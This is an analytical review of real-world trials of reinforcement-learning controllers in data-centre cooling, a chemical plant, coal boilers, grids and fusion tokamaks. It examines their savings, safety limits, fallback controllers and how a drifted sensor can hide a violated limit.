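$$x_t=\sum_{k=1}^{5}A_k x_{t-k}+\sum_{k=1}^{5}B_k u_{t-k}+C d_{t-1} .$$

Here $d$ contains the incoming water temperature and the servers' power, and $A_k$, $B_k$ and $C$ are tables of coefficients. Most coefficients were fixed at zero because a reading in one aisle depends only on nearby equipment, and similar locations shared the same values for the rest. The controller used the model to plan several steps ahead, carried out the first step, and planned again 30 seconds later with new readings. Replanning this often limits the damage from an inaccurate model.

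Lazic and colleagues compared the learned controller with the existing PID controllers by giving both the same targets. The learned controller ran for one day and the PID controllers for a week. The table gives the average cost of fan power and water, in unspecified units, when temperature and pressure were close to target.

| Incoming water | Server load (share of maximum) | PID, 1 week | Learned, 1 day |
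|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5°C | up to 0.7 | 95.3 | 106.4 |
| Above 20.5°C | up to 0.7 | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| Up to 20.5°C | above 0.7 | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5°C | above 0.7 | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All | all | 142.2 | 116.7 |

The learned controller's penalty score, where lower is better, was 12% higher than that of the PID controllers in the easiest conditions, 31% lower in the hardest and 18% lower overall. The score rises with the square of each fan and valve setting, so it overstates the cost of running equipment hard. The saving in money was 6%. The paper's better-known figure of about 9% comes from another version of the controller, which controlled the cold-aisle temperature directly instead of the temperature of the air leaving each unit. Lazic and colleagues attribute that saving partly to joint control of all the air handlers and partly to running at slightly higher values, and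 they describe it as a potential saving that longer experiments would have to confirm.

The paper gives less evidence on safety than on cost, and it includes no count of violations. Readings stayed near their targets most of the time, though the PID controllers kept the temperature closer to its target. The paper showed that a team can explore on a live server floor for a few hours and then control the floor for a day, which was new at the time.

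### Alternating days with the old controller

If one controller runs for a day and another for a week, differences in weather and workload can distort the comparison. Luo and colleagues made a much fairer comparison by alternating BCOOLER, their controller for commercial cooling plants, with Trane's rule-based controller each day. They did this for three months at each of two sites, a chiller plant serving several university buildings and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The team discarded the first two hours of data after every handover so that conditions left by one controller would not distort the other's results.

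They then sorted the remaining hours into groups $b$ with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group. The overall saving is in effect

$$S=\sum_b w_b\left(1-\frac{E_b^{\text{learned}}}{E_b^{\text{rules}}}\right) ,$$

where $E_b$ is average energy use in a group and $w_b$ is the share of time spent in it.

An invented example shows how differences in weather can distort the comparison. In hot hours, a plant uses 500 kW under rule-based control and 480 kW under the learned controller, a saving of 4%. In cool hours, it uses 300 kW and 255 kW, a saving of 15%. If 60% of the rule-based hours are hot but only 40% of the learned controller's are, the raw averages are 420 kW and 345 kW, which looks like a saving of 18%. Calculating the savings separately for hot and cool hours and weighting them equally gives 9.5%.

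BCOOLER saved about 9% at the university and 13% at the complex. The baseline was good because engineers had tuned the rule-based controller while preparing the plants for the trial. Luo and colleagues show the trend for one site, where the cumulative saving grew over time. They suggest that more data, software fixes and autumn weather may all have contributed, but the trial can't separate these causes.

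Because the networks were retrained daily, the trial tested a succession of policies. A safe day in August was evidence about the August networks and the checks around them, but only indirect evidence about the networks that ran in October. The checks changed less, so the trial tested them for longer than any other part of the system.

Daily alternation also produced about 90 handovers per site, and a safe handover is what the fallback controller has to provide. The team discarded the two hours of data after each one. That is right for measuring energy, but those data could have shown whether the rule-based controller ever struggled with a plant that BCOOLER had left warmer or with fewer machines running. The paper does not report them separately. In any case, most of these handovers were scheduled, so few would have happened during an emergency.

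### How the limits worked in practice

Software always enforced BCOOLER's 59 action constraints, but the building managers accepted a small amount of violation of its 24 observation constraints. At the site with reported results, BCOOLER met the observation constraints most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did.

Comparing how often the two controllers break a limit is more informative than counting one controller's violations alone. If both break it equally often, the limit may be too tight, or the plant may be unable to meet it in some weather. However, the comparison doesn't measure severity. If one controller exceeds a water temperature limit by a tenth of a degree for an hour and the other exceeds it by three degrees for an hour, both have one hour in violation.

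Some of the limits also changed during the trial. Engineers regularly compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the rule-based controller, and several times found the old controller taking actions that BCOOLER would have taken if the constraints had allowed it. They worked with Trane to relax those constraints. They also had to resolve the conflicts that sometimes left no permitted action. Suppose one rule requires at least 100 litres of water a second whenever two chillers run, while a manager's custom setting caps the flow at 90. With two chillers running, no command satisfies both. (This conflict is invented, but the real ones also arose from interactions between rules and managers' settings.)

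The plant automatically returned to the rule-based controller if the list of actions was empty, whether from a conflict or a software bug, just as it did after a large violation. After any switch-off, manual or automatic, only a person at Trane could turn BCOOLER back on. This prevented the software from repeatedly switching control between BCOOLER and the rule-based controller.

Luo and colleagues do not report how often BCOOLER was switched off or how they counted the hours that followed, which makes the results harder to interpret. If a controller is switched off whenever conditions become difficult, its results look better than if it had handled those hours itself. Readers would also judge BCOOLER's reliability differently if it had been switched off ten times in three months rather than never.

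Exploration continued throughout. In 5% of steps, or about 14 a day, the software chose at random among the remaining candidates with probabilities

$$P(a_i)=\frac{e^{\beta s_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta s_j}} ,\qquad s_i=-\mu_i+\alpha\sigma_i .$$

In exploratory steps, the score $s_i$ is higher when the networks predict lower energy use $\mu_i$ for action $a_i$, and when their energy predictions vary more, as measured by $\sigma_i$. In ordinary steps, this variation lowers the score instead. Variation in the temperature or flow predictions counted against an action in both kinds of step, because the pessimistic filter ran first. BCOOLER therefore explored actions whose energy use was uncertain, while avoiding those whose safety was uncertain according to the networks' predictions. Over about 45 days in control, it took about 650 exploratory actions at each site.

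Fixed rules chose how many chillers to run, which was the decision with the longest-lasting consequences, and BCOOLER chose only the other settings. The engineers also excluded from the trial the order in which chillers take turns running, because it can change only every few weeks. These choices were sensible, but they mean that the savings and the safety record came from a combination of learned and hand-written control. Another operator who let a learned policy stop chillers would be running a system that this trial did not test.

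### When the sensor behind the limit is wrong

As described in the first section, BCOOLER set the chillers to 47°F because the chillers' sensors read 2°F higher than the sensor in the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. This correction was valid if the pipe sensor was accurate, but the readings would have been the same if the chillers' sensors were accurate and the pipe sensor read 2°F too low.

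| | Pipe sensor accurate | Chiller sensor accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Real water temperature, chiller set to 45°F | 43°F | 45°F |
| Real water temperature, chiller set to 47°F | 45°F | 47°F |
| Pipe reading, chiller set to 47°F | 45°F | 45°F |

In the last column, a chiller set to 45°F already delivers water exactly at the limit. BCOOLER's command raises the water to 2°F above the limit, yet the plant's records show no violation. The safety filter, the automatic switch-off and the comparison of violation rates all depend on the pipe sensor, so none of them would detect the error. The electricity meter would show a real saving, because warmer water takes less energy to produce. The saving would be about 4%, using the previous section's estimate of 3.5% of chiller power per degree Celsius.

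A learned controller rewarded for saving energy raises the water temperature until the pipe sensor reads the upper limit. If the sensor reads low, the real water is then warmer than the limit. A conventional controller with a cautious setpoint may run for years without anyone noticing the same fault. An error of two degrees Fahrenheit matters little in a shopping centre, but a larger error would make the water warmer still.

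Luo and colleagues found the drift by looking at hours when only one chiller was running. All the water in the pipe then came from that chiller, so the two sensors should have agreed, though accurate sensors may differ slightly when they sit at different points. This check can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is at fault. To identify the faulty one, operators need a third measurement, most simply from a freshly calibrated thermometer.

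A heat balance can also reveal thermometer errors. At a flow of 100 litres a second, a temperature error of 1.1°C corresponds to about 460 kW of heat. In a data centre, electricity meters provide a measure of the servers' heat that does not depend on water sensors. If the heat the water appears to carry away differs by 460 kW from the heat the building produces, and the flow meter is accurate, someone should check the thermometers before letting a policy run close to a limit.

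Recalibrating a sensor is risky, as the first section explained, but the automatic switch-off protects against part of that risk. If a technician corrects the chiller's sensor and the water warms to 47°F, an accurate pipe sensor will register the violation. If the technician instead corrects a faulty pipe sensor, its reading will jump at once and also register the violation. The fallback controller therefore protects the plant when the calibration changes, but not from a sensor error that has persisted for months.

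Statistical protection against bad readings usually addresses faults other than sensor drift. Lazic and colleagues used the median of each local group of sensors, so one broken sensor in a group of three could not mislead the controller. But a median also ignores a single sensor that correctly reports a hot spot. Ali and colleagues, whose system controls air conditioning in buildings, prove a bound on how far any single corrupt reading can shift their forecasts. That bound does not cover a drifted sensor, which corrupts every reading it sends.

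### Widening authority in stages

Zhan and colleagues limited the possible harm by starting their policy on only some of the cooling units. They tested it in two rooms of a large Chinese data centre that hosted a video-sharing website, with server loads of about 550 and 610 kW. The operator first allowed the policy to run four units in each room. After good results it allowed six, and then all eleven in Room A and all ten in Room B. The policy directly set each unit's fan speed and water valve every five minutes.

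The table shows the energy used by the cooling units as a percentage of the energy used by the servers.

| Units under the policy | Period in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PID control) | 5–6 May, daytime | 4.32–4.42 | 6.03–6.04 |
| 4 | 7–9 May, daytime | 3.62–3.68 | 5.16–5.19 |
| 6 | 23–29 September | 3.63 | 5.06 |
| All | 11–12 November (A), 30 October–1 November (B) | 3.40 | 4.85 |

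The reductions range from 14 to 21%. Zhan and colleagues report more than 2,000 hours of operation over the year without the cold-aisle temperature exceeding its 25°C limit. That limit is two degrees below the top of ASHRAE's recommended range, so a small violation would probably have been harmless.

Starting with four units is safer because the other six or seven remain under PID control and can compensate for a bad command. This also makes the early stages weaker evidence about the later ones, since a policy that cools too little may look safe while the PID-controlled units supply the missing cooling. In the table, the policy ran every unit for only 24 hours in Room A and 55 hours in Room B, so most of the 2,000 hours cannot be treated as a test of full control unless we know how they were divided between the stages.

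The timing weakens the energy comparison too. The 21% figure for November comes from a comparison with PID control on 6 May, half a year earlier. Two longer runs in Room B were closer together, with the policy controlling four units from 17 June to 1 July and PID control following from 2 to 16 July. Cooling used less energy under the policy at every server load, and both controllers kept the relevant aisles below 25°C. But Zhan and colleagues ran each controller in a single block, whereas Luo and colleagues alternated them.

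Other checks make it unlikely that the season explains the whole saving. When the policy took over all the units in the autumn, the energy ratio fell markedly while the server load and incoming water temperature stayed about the same. A saving is also to be expected because a fan's power rises with the cube of its speed. One fan at full speed and another at 40% use about 55% more power than two fans at 70%, although both pairs move the same amount of air. Coordinating the fans avoids such uneven speeds, which saves power without warming the servers. The aisles near the controlled units were slightly cooler under the policy.

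The percentages apply to the cooling units alone. In Room A, the units' power fell from about 24 to 20 kW, while the servers drew more than 550 kW. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly further, which could have made the chillers and pumps use more power. Zhan and colleagues saw no noticeable change in the speed of the chilled-water pumps or the temperature of the incoming water. They did not report chiller power, which would have shown whether the chillers offset any of the savings.

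Their system relied on a penalty in the reward to keep temperatures within limits. For each cold-aisle sensor reading $T$ and limit $\rho$, the penalty was proportional to

$$\ln\left(1+e^{T-\rho}\right) .$$

The penalty is 0.13 at two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above it. Unlike a penalty that starts only outside the permitted range, it encourages the policy to keep a margin below the limit. But it does not prohibit any action, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that it may not ensure safety in some special conditions.

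They also smoothed the commands by sending the average of the policy's latest output and the previous four. If the policy's output suddenly rose by 50 percentage points of fan speed, the fan would speed up by 10 points immediately and by the full 50 after 20 minutes. Smoothing protects equipment and filters out erratic commands, but it delays the response to a real emergency. In the illustrative room from the first section, with cooling at 95% of what it needs, the air would warm by about 1.5 K before the full correction arrived.

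Global Data Solutions, the data-centre company that supported the experiments, helped pay for the work and employs four of the paper's thirteen authors. Trane staff co-wrote the BCOOLER paper, and Google staff wrote the paper on the server-floor trial. Such trials need the operator's cooperation, and operators have good reason not to overheat their customers' servers. Still, no outside group appears to have checked the violation logs from any of the three trials.

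### Two methods that failed on real equipment

The Chinese operator would not let Zhan and colleagues try rival methods in the production rooms, so they built a test bed with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Each method controlled the test bed for six hours at each of three loads, between 4.9 and 8.0 kW, with a stricter limit of 22°C. Conservative Q-learning saved energy but broke the limit, and so did CCA, an earlier RL method for data-centre cooling. The policy that later ran the production rooms, or one trained in the same way, stayed within the limit at every load.

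CCA was at a disadvantage because it was designed to learn by trial and error in a simulator, but Zhan and colleagues trained it only on historical records. The result for conservative Q-learning is more worrying because it was designed to learn from records. Both policies had also learned from unusually varied data, collected under many loads and settings. An operator who installed either policy based on offline training alone would have overheated the aisle.

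The test bed was much simpler than a production room. The policy controlled one temperature setpoint, and the cooling unit adjusted its own fan and compressor to reach it. Success there is little evidence that a method could coordinate ten units, but an operator has no reason to trust a method with a large system if it can't hold one temperature on a small one. Such a rig is also one of the few places where engineers can let a policy fail on real hardware, and more teams could build one.

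### Trials since 2025 and the move to liquid cooling

Companies have announced several live trials since then, mostly in press releases that give results without the details needed to check them. FLUIX AI (2026), a San Francisco start-up, let its software control cooling at TenHats, a 2 MW data centre in Knoxville, for several months. The software combines RL with physical models and examples of operators' actions. The company reports that the site stayed within its service limits while the software was in full control, and TenHats has since signed a contract to keep using it.

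The site's power usage effectiveness (PUE), its total electricity use divided by what the computers use, fell from 1.36 to 1.27. FLUIX AI used a model to estimate the saving at about 17 kW. If both numbers describe the same period, the computers were drawing only about 190 kW, roughly an eighth of the load the company assumed in its projection for a full site. A nearly empty data centre has a lot of spare cooling, so months without a breach are weak evidence of how the system would perform in a full one. FLUIX AI says it still has to validate the system at full load.

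Racks of AI processors are harder to cool because thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds. These racks often use liquid cooling, in which a coolant distribution unit, made up of pumps and a heat exchanger, circulates liquid through them. According to Phaidra (2026), a company that sells learned controllers, a PID controller on such a unit reacts three to five minutes late because it responds only after the coolant has warmed. Phaidra's controller uses the racks' power readings to act in advance, with an effective delay of under ten seconds. In live A/B tests with the chip maker NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave, it reduced temperature overshoot by 75 to 80% compared with a well-tuned PID controller. According to Phaidra's *Liquid Cooling Agent*, overshoot fell from 5 or 6°C to about 1°C.

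These tests are valuable because they measured a safety quantity during sudden changes in load, whereas most cooling trials measure energy use under ordinary loads. They do not show how much of the improvement came from RL. The PID controller responded only after the coolant temperature changed, while the learned controller also received power readings. A conventional controller given the same readings might have achieved much of the improvement. Phaidra trained its controller in a simulator and reports that the controller kept learning after it was installed on a 100 MW cluster. None of these announcements describes the limits on that learning.

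The company and its partners intend to use the steadier temperature to run warmer coolant, which would save energy at the chillers. The plant would then depend on the learned controller to stay within its temperature limit. As an invented example, suppose coolant must not exceed 45°C. Under PID control with an overshoot of 6°C, it can run at 39°C. With the learned controller's overshoot of 1°C, an operator might raise it to 43°C and still peak at 44°C. If the power readings then fail and the PID controller takes over, the next surge could push the coolant to 49°C. An operator would need to test the fallback controller at the new temperature before warming the coolant, and Phaidra's announcement reports no such test.

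CoreWeave is nevertheless extending the system across its liquid-cooled fleet. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has extended its simulator-trained policy to its air-cooled data centres, while most of its newest AI data centres use liquid cooling.

In Japan, NTT Data and the air-conditioning manufacturer Daikin planned a trial that would coordinate air conditioning, liquid cooling and the equipment that supplies them with cold water. Refindustry's *NTT Data and Daikin Test AI-Based Data Center Cooling Control* dates its start to July 2026. The software estimates temperatures inside the servers from their power use and other indirect data, for sites where the operator cannot read them directly. The companies have not said whether the software uses RL. According to Cooling Post's *Using AI to predict the thermal state of servers*, they plan to verify the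 software in one of NTT Data's data centres during the 2026 fiscal year and sell it the year after. The sensor problem will be harder here, because a limit on an estimated temperature is only as reliable as the model that produces the estimate. To check the estimates, the companies would need to measure the internal temperatures of at least some servers.

An earlier pilot in Bonn used a different kind of software, which combines physical equations with models fitted to data. NTT DATA's *AI in action* reports that chillers there used 19.1% less energy at the outdoor temperatures of the first few months. The plant did not apply the software's suggestions if communication failed, if setpoints left their permitted ranges or if staff had selected manual mode. Any controller that sends commands from a separate server needs a communication check, which is easy to add.

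Savings from these projects are hard to compare because they are measured differently. The 19.1% saving in Bonn is in chiller energy. The improvement at TenHats is 6.6% when measured by PUE, but 25% when measured by the electricity used for everything except computing. Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) reports a saving of 900 MWh a year in Frankfurt and a 10% improvement in PUE in Singapore. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be little guide to what another site can save.

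### Heat waves, failures and ageing equipment

Most trials take place when plants have capacity to spare. Luo and colleagues ran theirs mainly between the warm and cool seasons, with one site's results covering 19 July to 1 November 2021. They hoped that the varied conditions would help the controller to work all year round. Their results suggest that it would save less in a hot summer, because BCOOLER saved least when the weather was hot and the load high. They think the machines were then running close to capacity, which left the controller few ways to improve on existing practice. In the invented example of hot and cool hours, the saving would fall from 9.5% to 5.1% if 90% of the year's hours were hot.

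Heat waves matter more for safety than those percentages suggest, because when every chiller is needed, neither the policy nor the fallback controller has a spare machine to help it recover from the policy's bad choices. An operator could restrict the policy to outdoor temperatures already covered by a trial and extend the range a few degrees at a time, as the Chinese operator did when it extended control from four units to six. This would delay part of the saving by a summer or two.

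None of the three detailed accounts describes stopping a fan, pump or chiller on purpose to test the policy's response. Zhan and colleagues' test bed had only one cooling unit, so it could not have shown how a policy redistributes work after a failure. Staff could run a mild version of this test in a production room during planned maintenance, when they switch off one unit anyway and have time to prepare a spare. The policy would control the remaining units, with a person watching and a lower temperature limit for the switch-off. The test would also show how the policy responds to a unit that reports a fan speed but moves no air.

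Sudden changes in load have received a little more attention. Zhan and colleagues recorded one case in which the load on a rack dropped sharply and later rose again. The cooling unit under their policy adjusted its fan and valve, while a nearby unit under PID control kept its fan speed constant and barely moved its valve. But the rack was a small part of a 600 kW room, and the total load changed much less. Lazic and colleagues' controller planned on the assumption that the servers' power would stay constant, and corrected itself only when new readings arrived. That worked on a floor with a steady load, but the assumption would be a poor one for a cluster of AI processors that all start work together.

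None of these trials ran long enough to show the effects of ageing. Chillers lose efficiency over months or years, so a plant may be in nearly the same condition at the start and end of a three-month trial. BCOOLER's daily retraining could adjust to a slow decline, provided that the sensors drifted less than the machines. Zhan and colleagues propose collecting new records and retraining every few months, so each new policy needs some new evidence of its own. Lazic and colleagues expected that long operation might require further exploration to deal with drift and rare conditions, but they did not address the question.

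A learned controller may also change how quickly equipment ages. In the Chinese server room, several fans held almost the same speed for long periods under PID control, while the policy adjusted them throughout. A valve that moves every five minutes makes about 105,000 movements a year. These could wear it out early, depending on the valve and the size of the movements, but a fourteen-day run is too short to tell. Maintenance records from plants that have used such controllers for several years would be better evidence, though none of these trials has published any.

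## Trials in chemical plants, power stations and fusion machines

A learned controller has operated two valves at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, for more than four years, far longer than any of the three cooling trials lasted. The plant belongs to ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber, and the controller comes from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems. Engineers have also tried RL on coal-fired boilers and fusion machines, where the time available to correct a mistake and the consequences of making one are very different.

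### Two valves on a distillation column

The column at Yokkaichi separates butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. It runs on waste heat topped up with steam. Operators want to use as much waste heat as possible, but they must also keep the column's liquid level steady or the product suffers. Rain or snow can quickly upset this balance, and neither PID controllers nor more advanced conventional software had been able to maintain it. Operators adjusted the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa.

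According to Yokogawa (2022), the company and JSR, the plant's owner at the time, first trained the policy in a simulator built from the plant's design information. They then replayed past operating data to see what the policy would have done when problems occurred, and ran it on live data while experienced operators judged its instructions. For six months, operators read the policy's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The policy then controlled the valves directly for 35 days (840 hours), starting on 17 January 2022. Operators working at their previous pace would have made about 3,400 adjustments in that time. ENEOS reports no manual takeover and no product outside its specification.

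The AI model "was never the only safety barrier", according to Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS. Rule-based limits restricted the policy's commands throughout. The plant's alarms, emergency shutdown and interlocks (devices that block an operation unless certain conditions hold) stayed active, and operators could stop the policy and return to normal operation.

The six months of review are weaker evidence than they sound, because only the recommendations that operators accepted were tried on the column. If operators rejected 5% (an invented figure), a policy acting every 15 minutes would carry out about five commands a day that they would have rejected, once it had direct control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they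 had not thought of. Another team copying this procedure should keep the rejected recommendations, since they show which situations to test before the handover.

ENEOS formally adopted the controller in 2023. By then it had run for most of a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reported that maintaining the liquid level took 40% less steam than under manual control. This figure does not cover the plant's other steam use.

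The company's accounts differ on whether the same model stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown, which matters for safety. The 2023 announcement says that it could, even though engineers had modified the plant during the shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. According to the later account, a new, more stable version started work in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day trial. The announcement may refer to a different modification. But if engineers revised the model because of the shutdown, the episode shows only that they could adapt it, which is a much weaker result than a policy coping with a changed plant unaided. A revision would also mean that the 35-day trial and the following years tested different models.

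All of these accounts come from Yokogawa, its customer or an article Yokogawa paid for. None includes a log of violations or a record of how often operators switched the controller off after the trial. The best evidence beyond Yokogawa's word is probably that ENEOS still uses the controller, even though it would lose saleable product if the column ran badly. That suggests the owner is satisfied, but it doesn't show how close the column has come to trouble.

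Yokogawa has since taken on a larger task at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated policies control the unit that strips acid gases from natural gas with a solvent called amine. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents at Fadhili* (2025) describes a three-phase introduction, again with training in a simulator first and the existing safety functions in place. In initial results, the unit used 10 to 15% less amine and steam, and Cook (2025) also reports about 5% less electricity. The detailed evaluation was still under way. Using less amine and steam may bring the gas closer to its purity limit, so the margin to that limit would be as informative as the savings.

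In November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its plant control system, CENTUM, with AI functions as standard, including support for what it calls AI control (Yokogawa, 2026). Much of the confidence in AI control at Yokkaichi came from an 18-month project around one column. Customers who buy the function still have to do their own simulator work and review.

### Advice for coal-fired boilers

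In coal-fired power stations, the control problem is larger and RL has been used more cautiously. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system installed at four stations in China. (Zhan later led the Chinese data-centre trial.) A boiler has 70 to 100 important continuous controls, such as the valves that feed air to the burners. Its internal pressure must stay below that of the surroundings, and steam temperature, steam pressure and emissions must stay within limits.

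DeepThermal advises the operators of these boilers, although it is sometimes described as controlling them. A screen shows each control's present value above the recommended one, coloured red or yellow if the two differ much, and the operator decides what to change. The paper reasonably calls this deployment, but it is not evidence that the policy can run a boiler alone.

The team trained the policy on one to two years of records, supplemented by a simulator fitted to the same records. To avoid trusting the simulator too far, they added small random errors to its inputs and discarded any simulated step whose predicted outcome varied too much. They then reduced the reward $r$ for steps unlike those in the records:

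$$r' = \frac{r}{1+[\kappa(l-p)]^+} .$$

$p$ measures how common the situation and action are in the records, $l$ is a threshold, $\kappa$ sets the severity, and $[x]^+$ is zero when $x$ is negative. With $\kappa$ at 5, a step whose $p$ is 0.2 below $l$ earns half its reward. The reduction discourages unfamiliar actions without forbidding them. The test with random errors has a flaw that would matter in cooling, because a model that ignores the commands, like the one Luo and colleagues found, appears perfectly stable when the commands change.

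In live tests of one to two hours, operators followed the advice, and the largest rise in combustion efficiency in each test was between 0.31 and 0.65 percentage points. For a 600 MW unit, a rise of half a point would save more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year. But Zhan and colleagues compared the highest value in each test with the value at the start, which favours the policy. Even if efficiency only fluctuated around a fixed average with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of 20 independent readings would be about 0.37 points above that average. Other readings suggest that some of the gain was real. In one test, the carbon left in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%, so more of the coal was burning. A longer trial that alternated advice with normal operation, as BCOOLER's did, could show how much of the gain was real.

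The four stations passed acceptance checks by industry experts, but the published tests lasted only hours in total. They also measured the policy and the operators together, so if an operator ignored a dangerous recommendation, the system would stay safe and the results would not show that the policy was unsafe.

### Why electricity grids remain in simulation

RL is harder to test on the grid than in the power stations that supply it. Su and colleagues found that RL for power systems is rarely trained or tested in the real world, and then mainly in low-risk settings such as the energy management of buildings. Work on grids relies mostly on physical simulators or models fitted to data.

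Most of a grid's limits must hold at every instant, but one voltage-control method that Su and colleagues discuss adds up how far the voltage at each point falls outside 95% to 105% of its normal value. One point at 107% therefore counts the same as two points at 106%, although the higher voltage may be the one that damages equipment.

An operator also cannot make a grid safe by switching it off, because that would cause the blackout everyone is trying to prevent. Supply has to match demand continuously, and a fault in one place can overload lines elsewhere. Giving a policy control of only one battery or local network would limit the damage, much as the Chinese data centre began with four cooling units. But it would also leave out the interactions across the grid that make controlling it dangerous.

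### Seconds of control in a fusion machine

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel in which magnets confine a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its atoms. Instabilities can grow within milliseconds, according to *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), so a person cannot intervene in time. Yet researchers have let policies control tokamaks directly since the early 2020s.

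Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy in a physics simulator and ran it on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The policy controlled 19 magnetic coils, sending commands 10,000 times a second, and held the plasma in several shapes. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, ran a policy on DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. This policy learned from a model fitted to past experiments and adjusted the plasma to keep its pressure high and the predicted risk of a tearing instability low.

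The training differs because simulators of the magnetic field are good enough to train a policy for the coils but do not reliably predict how temperature and rotation vary across the plasma. For a test on DIII-D, Sonker, Hu and colleagues therefore fitted 25 neural networks to records of about 16,000 experiments, called shots, and trained their policies inside those networks (*Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, 2026).

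Each shot lasts four or five seconds, so the records cover only about 20 hours of plasma. They are probably still more useful for learning what the controls do than a far longer record from a rule-based cooling plant, because the tokamak's operators deliberately tried different settings over more than a decade.

The records contained smooth measurements that physicists had reconstructed after each shot, but a policy controlling the machine receives faster, noisier estimates. Sonker and colleagues trained another network to turn the reconstructed values into realistic live estimates and gave the policy only those. In simulation with live-style readings, this improved the score for controlling rotation from −1,032 to −405, where zero is perfect.

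They also built a second simulator with a different type of network, in case the policies were exploiting flaws in the first. In the first simulator, three alternative designs scored better at controlling rotation than a simple policy that received only the latest readings, although two of those leads were within statistical noise. In the second, all three scored worse than the simple policy. The team's own design, which also receives a summary of how the plasma has been evolving, scored best in both.

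In the live test, the policy was in control for two and a half seconds in each of two shots. It set the gas supply and the power of the particle beams and microwaves that heat the plasma, but did not control the magnets.

| Quantity controlled | Average target | Typical error | Error as a share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 139 km/s | 27 km/s | 20% |
| Electron temperature | 1.40 keV (about 16 million °C) | 0.72 keV | 52% |

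The temperature was already climbing steeply when the policy took over, and it stayed above the target. In the rotation shot, the readings jumped at the start, largely because of a measurement error. The policy responded by cutting beam power too much, then used the microwaves to bring the rotation back up. Sonker and colleagues describe the shots as demonstrations and do not claim a statistically significant improvement. They add that sensors and actuators often fail in live tests, but that their training does not yet include such failures.

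### Why a research tokamak can afford to fail

An error of 52% would end a cooling trial, but at DIII-D it spoiled part of one shot, which was going to end within seconds anyway. If a policy loses the plasma altogether, the plasma touches the wall, cools and goes out. The vessel holds too little fuel for the reaction to continue by itself, and no customers are waiting for the output. Research tokamaks have walls and supports designed to withstand many such events, because physicists study plasmas close to instability. After a pause to check the machine, the next shot starts from prepared conditions.

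This tolerance has limits, because a sudden loss of the plasma, called a disruption, puts heat and large forces on the vessel, and both grow with the size of the machine. Disruptions could not be routine in a tokamak large enough to generate electricity. Even a planned stop carries a risk of disruption, which researchers have used RL to reduce as the current falls. Sonker and colleagues rule out trial-and-error learning on the machine because of safety and cost, and time on DIII-D is too scarce to waste shots.

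Speed alone is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous a test is. The table compares the cases in this section with cooling, using broad judgements about typical installations.

| Equipment | Time to correct a mistake | Quality of simulator | Cost of a failure | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation column | Minutes | Good enough for training, followed by human review | Spoiled product; at worst a fire or leak | Manual control, then shutdown |
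| Coal-fired boiler | Seconds to minutes | Fitted to records, uncertain beyond them | Lost power, damaged boiler | Operator's settings, then shutdown |
| Electricity grid | Under a second to minutes | Detailed, but dependent on uncertain loads and equipment | Blackout | None for the grid as a whole |
| Research tokamak | Milliseconds to tenths of a second | Good for magnets, poor for temperature | A lost shot, wear on the vessel | End the shot |
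| Data-centre cooling | Seconds to half an hour | Good for average temperature, poor for hot spots | Interrupted service, damaged servers | Spare cooling, or servers switched off |

Although temperatures in a data centre change slowly, its cooling, like a power grid, has to keep running. Cutting off a distillation column's heat also stops the process that needs controlling, but servers keep producing heat when their cooling stops. The only way to stop that heat at its source is to interrupt the service that the cooling plant protects. A policy on a tokamak needs only a way to end the shot, while a policy in a data centre needs spare machines and a working fallback controller at all times.

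### What a cooling operator can borrow

The protection used at Yokkaichi would also work well for data-centre cooling. Alarms and shutdown devices that do not depend on the policy are as useful on a chiller as on a column. Replaying recorded problems to see what a new policy would have commanded is equally useful in both settings. The replay can't show how the plant would have responded, but it can expose an obviously bad command, such as reducing the water flow while a pump is failing.

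Both of the DIII-D team's precautions would also be easy to copy. Cooling engineers who fill gaps and remove faulty readings before training create the same mismatch between cleaned training records and raw live data. When a digital twin predicts a saving of 3 or 4%, a second twin of a different design would show whether the saving depends on the first one's errors. If both twins were fitted to the same records, agreement between them would be encouraging but not conclusive.

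Human review is practical only for slow decisions. A person can review a dozen setpoints every 15 minutes, at least for a while, but not the fans and valves of many dozens of air handlers every 30 seconds, or a liquid-cooling loop that has to respond within ten seconds. For those systems, engineers would have to run the policy in shadow mode and review its behaviour afterwards, before giving it any control.

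ENEOS's choice of task is harder to imitate in a cooling plant. Sakura's team chose a job that still needed people rather than replace conventional controllers that already worked. A cooling plant usually has an automatic controller that does the job adequately, which leaves less room for a learned one to improve on it. This may partly explain why BCOOLER saved a much smaller share of its plants' energy than the Yokkaichi controller did of its steam. But the cooling plant's automatic controller is also a fallback that doesn't get worse with disuse. At Yokkaichi the fallback is a group of operators who used to adjust the valves about 96 times a day and now seldom need to, so the plant would do well to let them practise.

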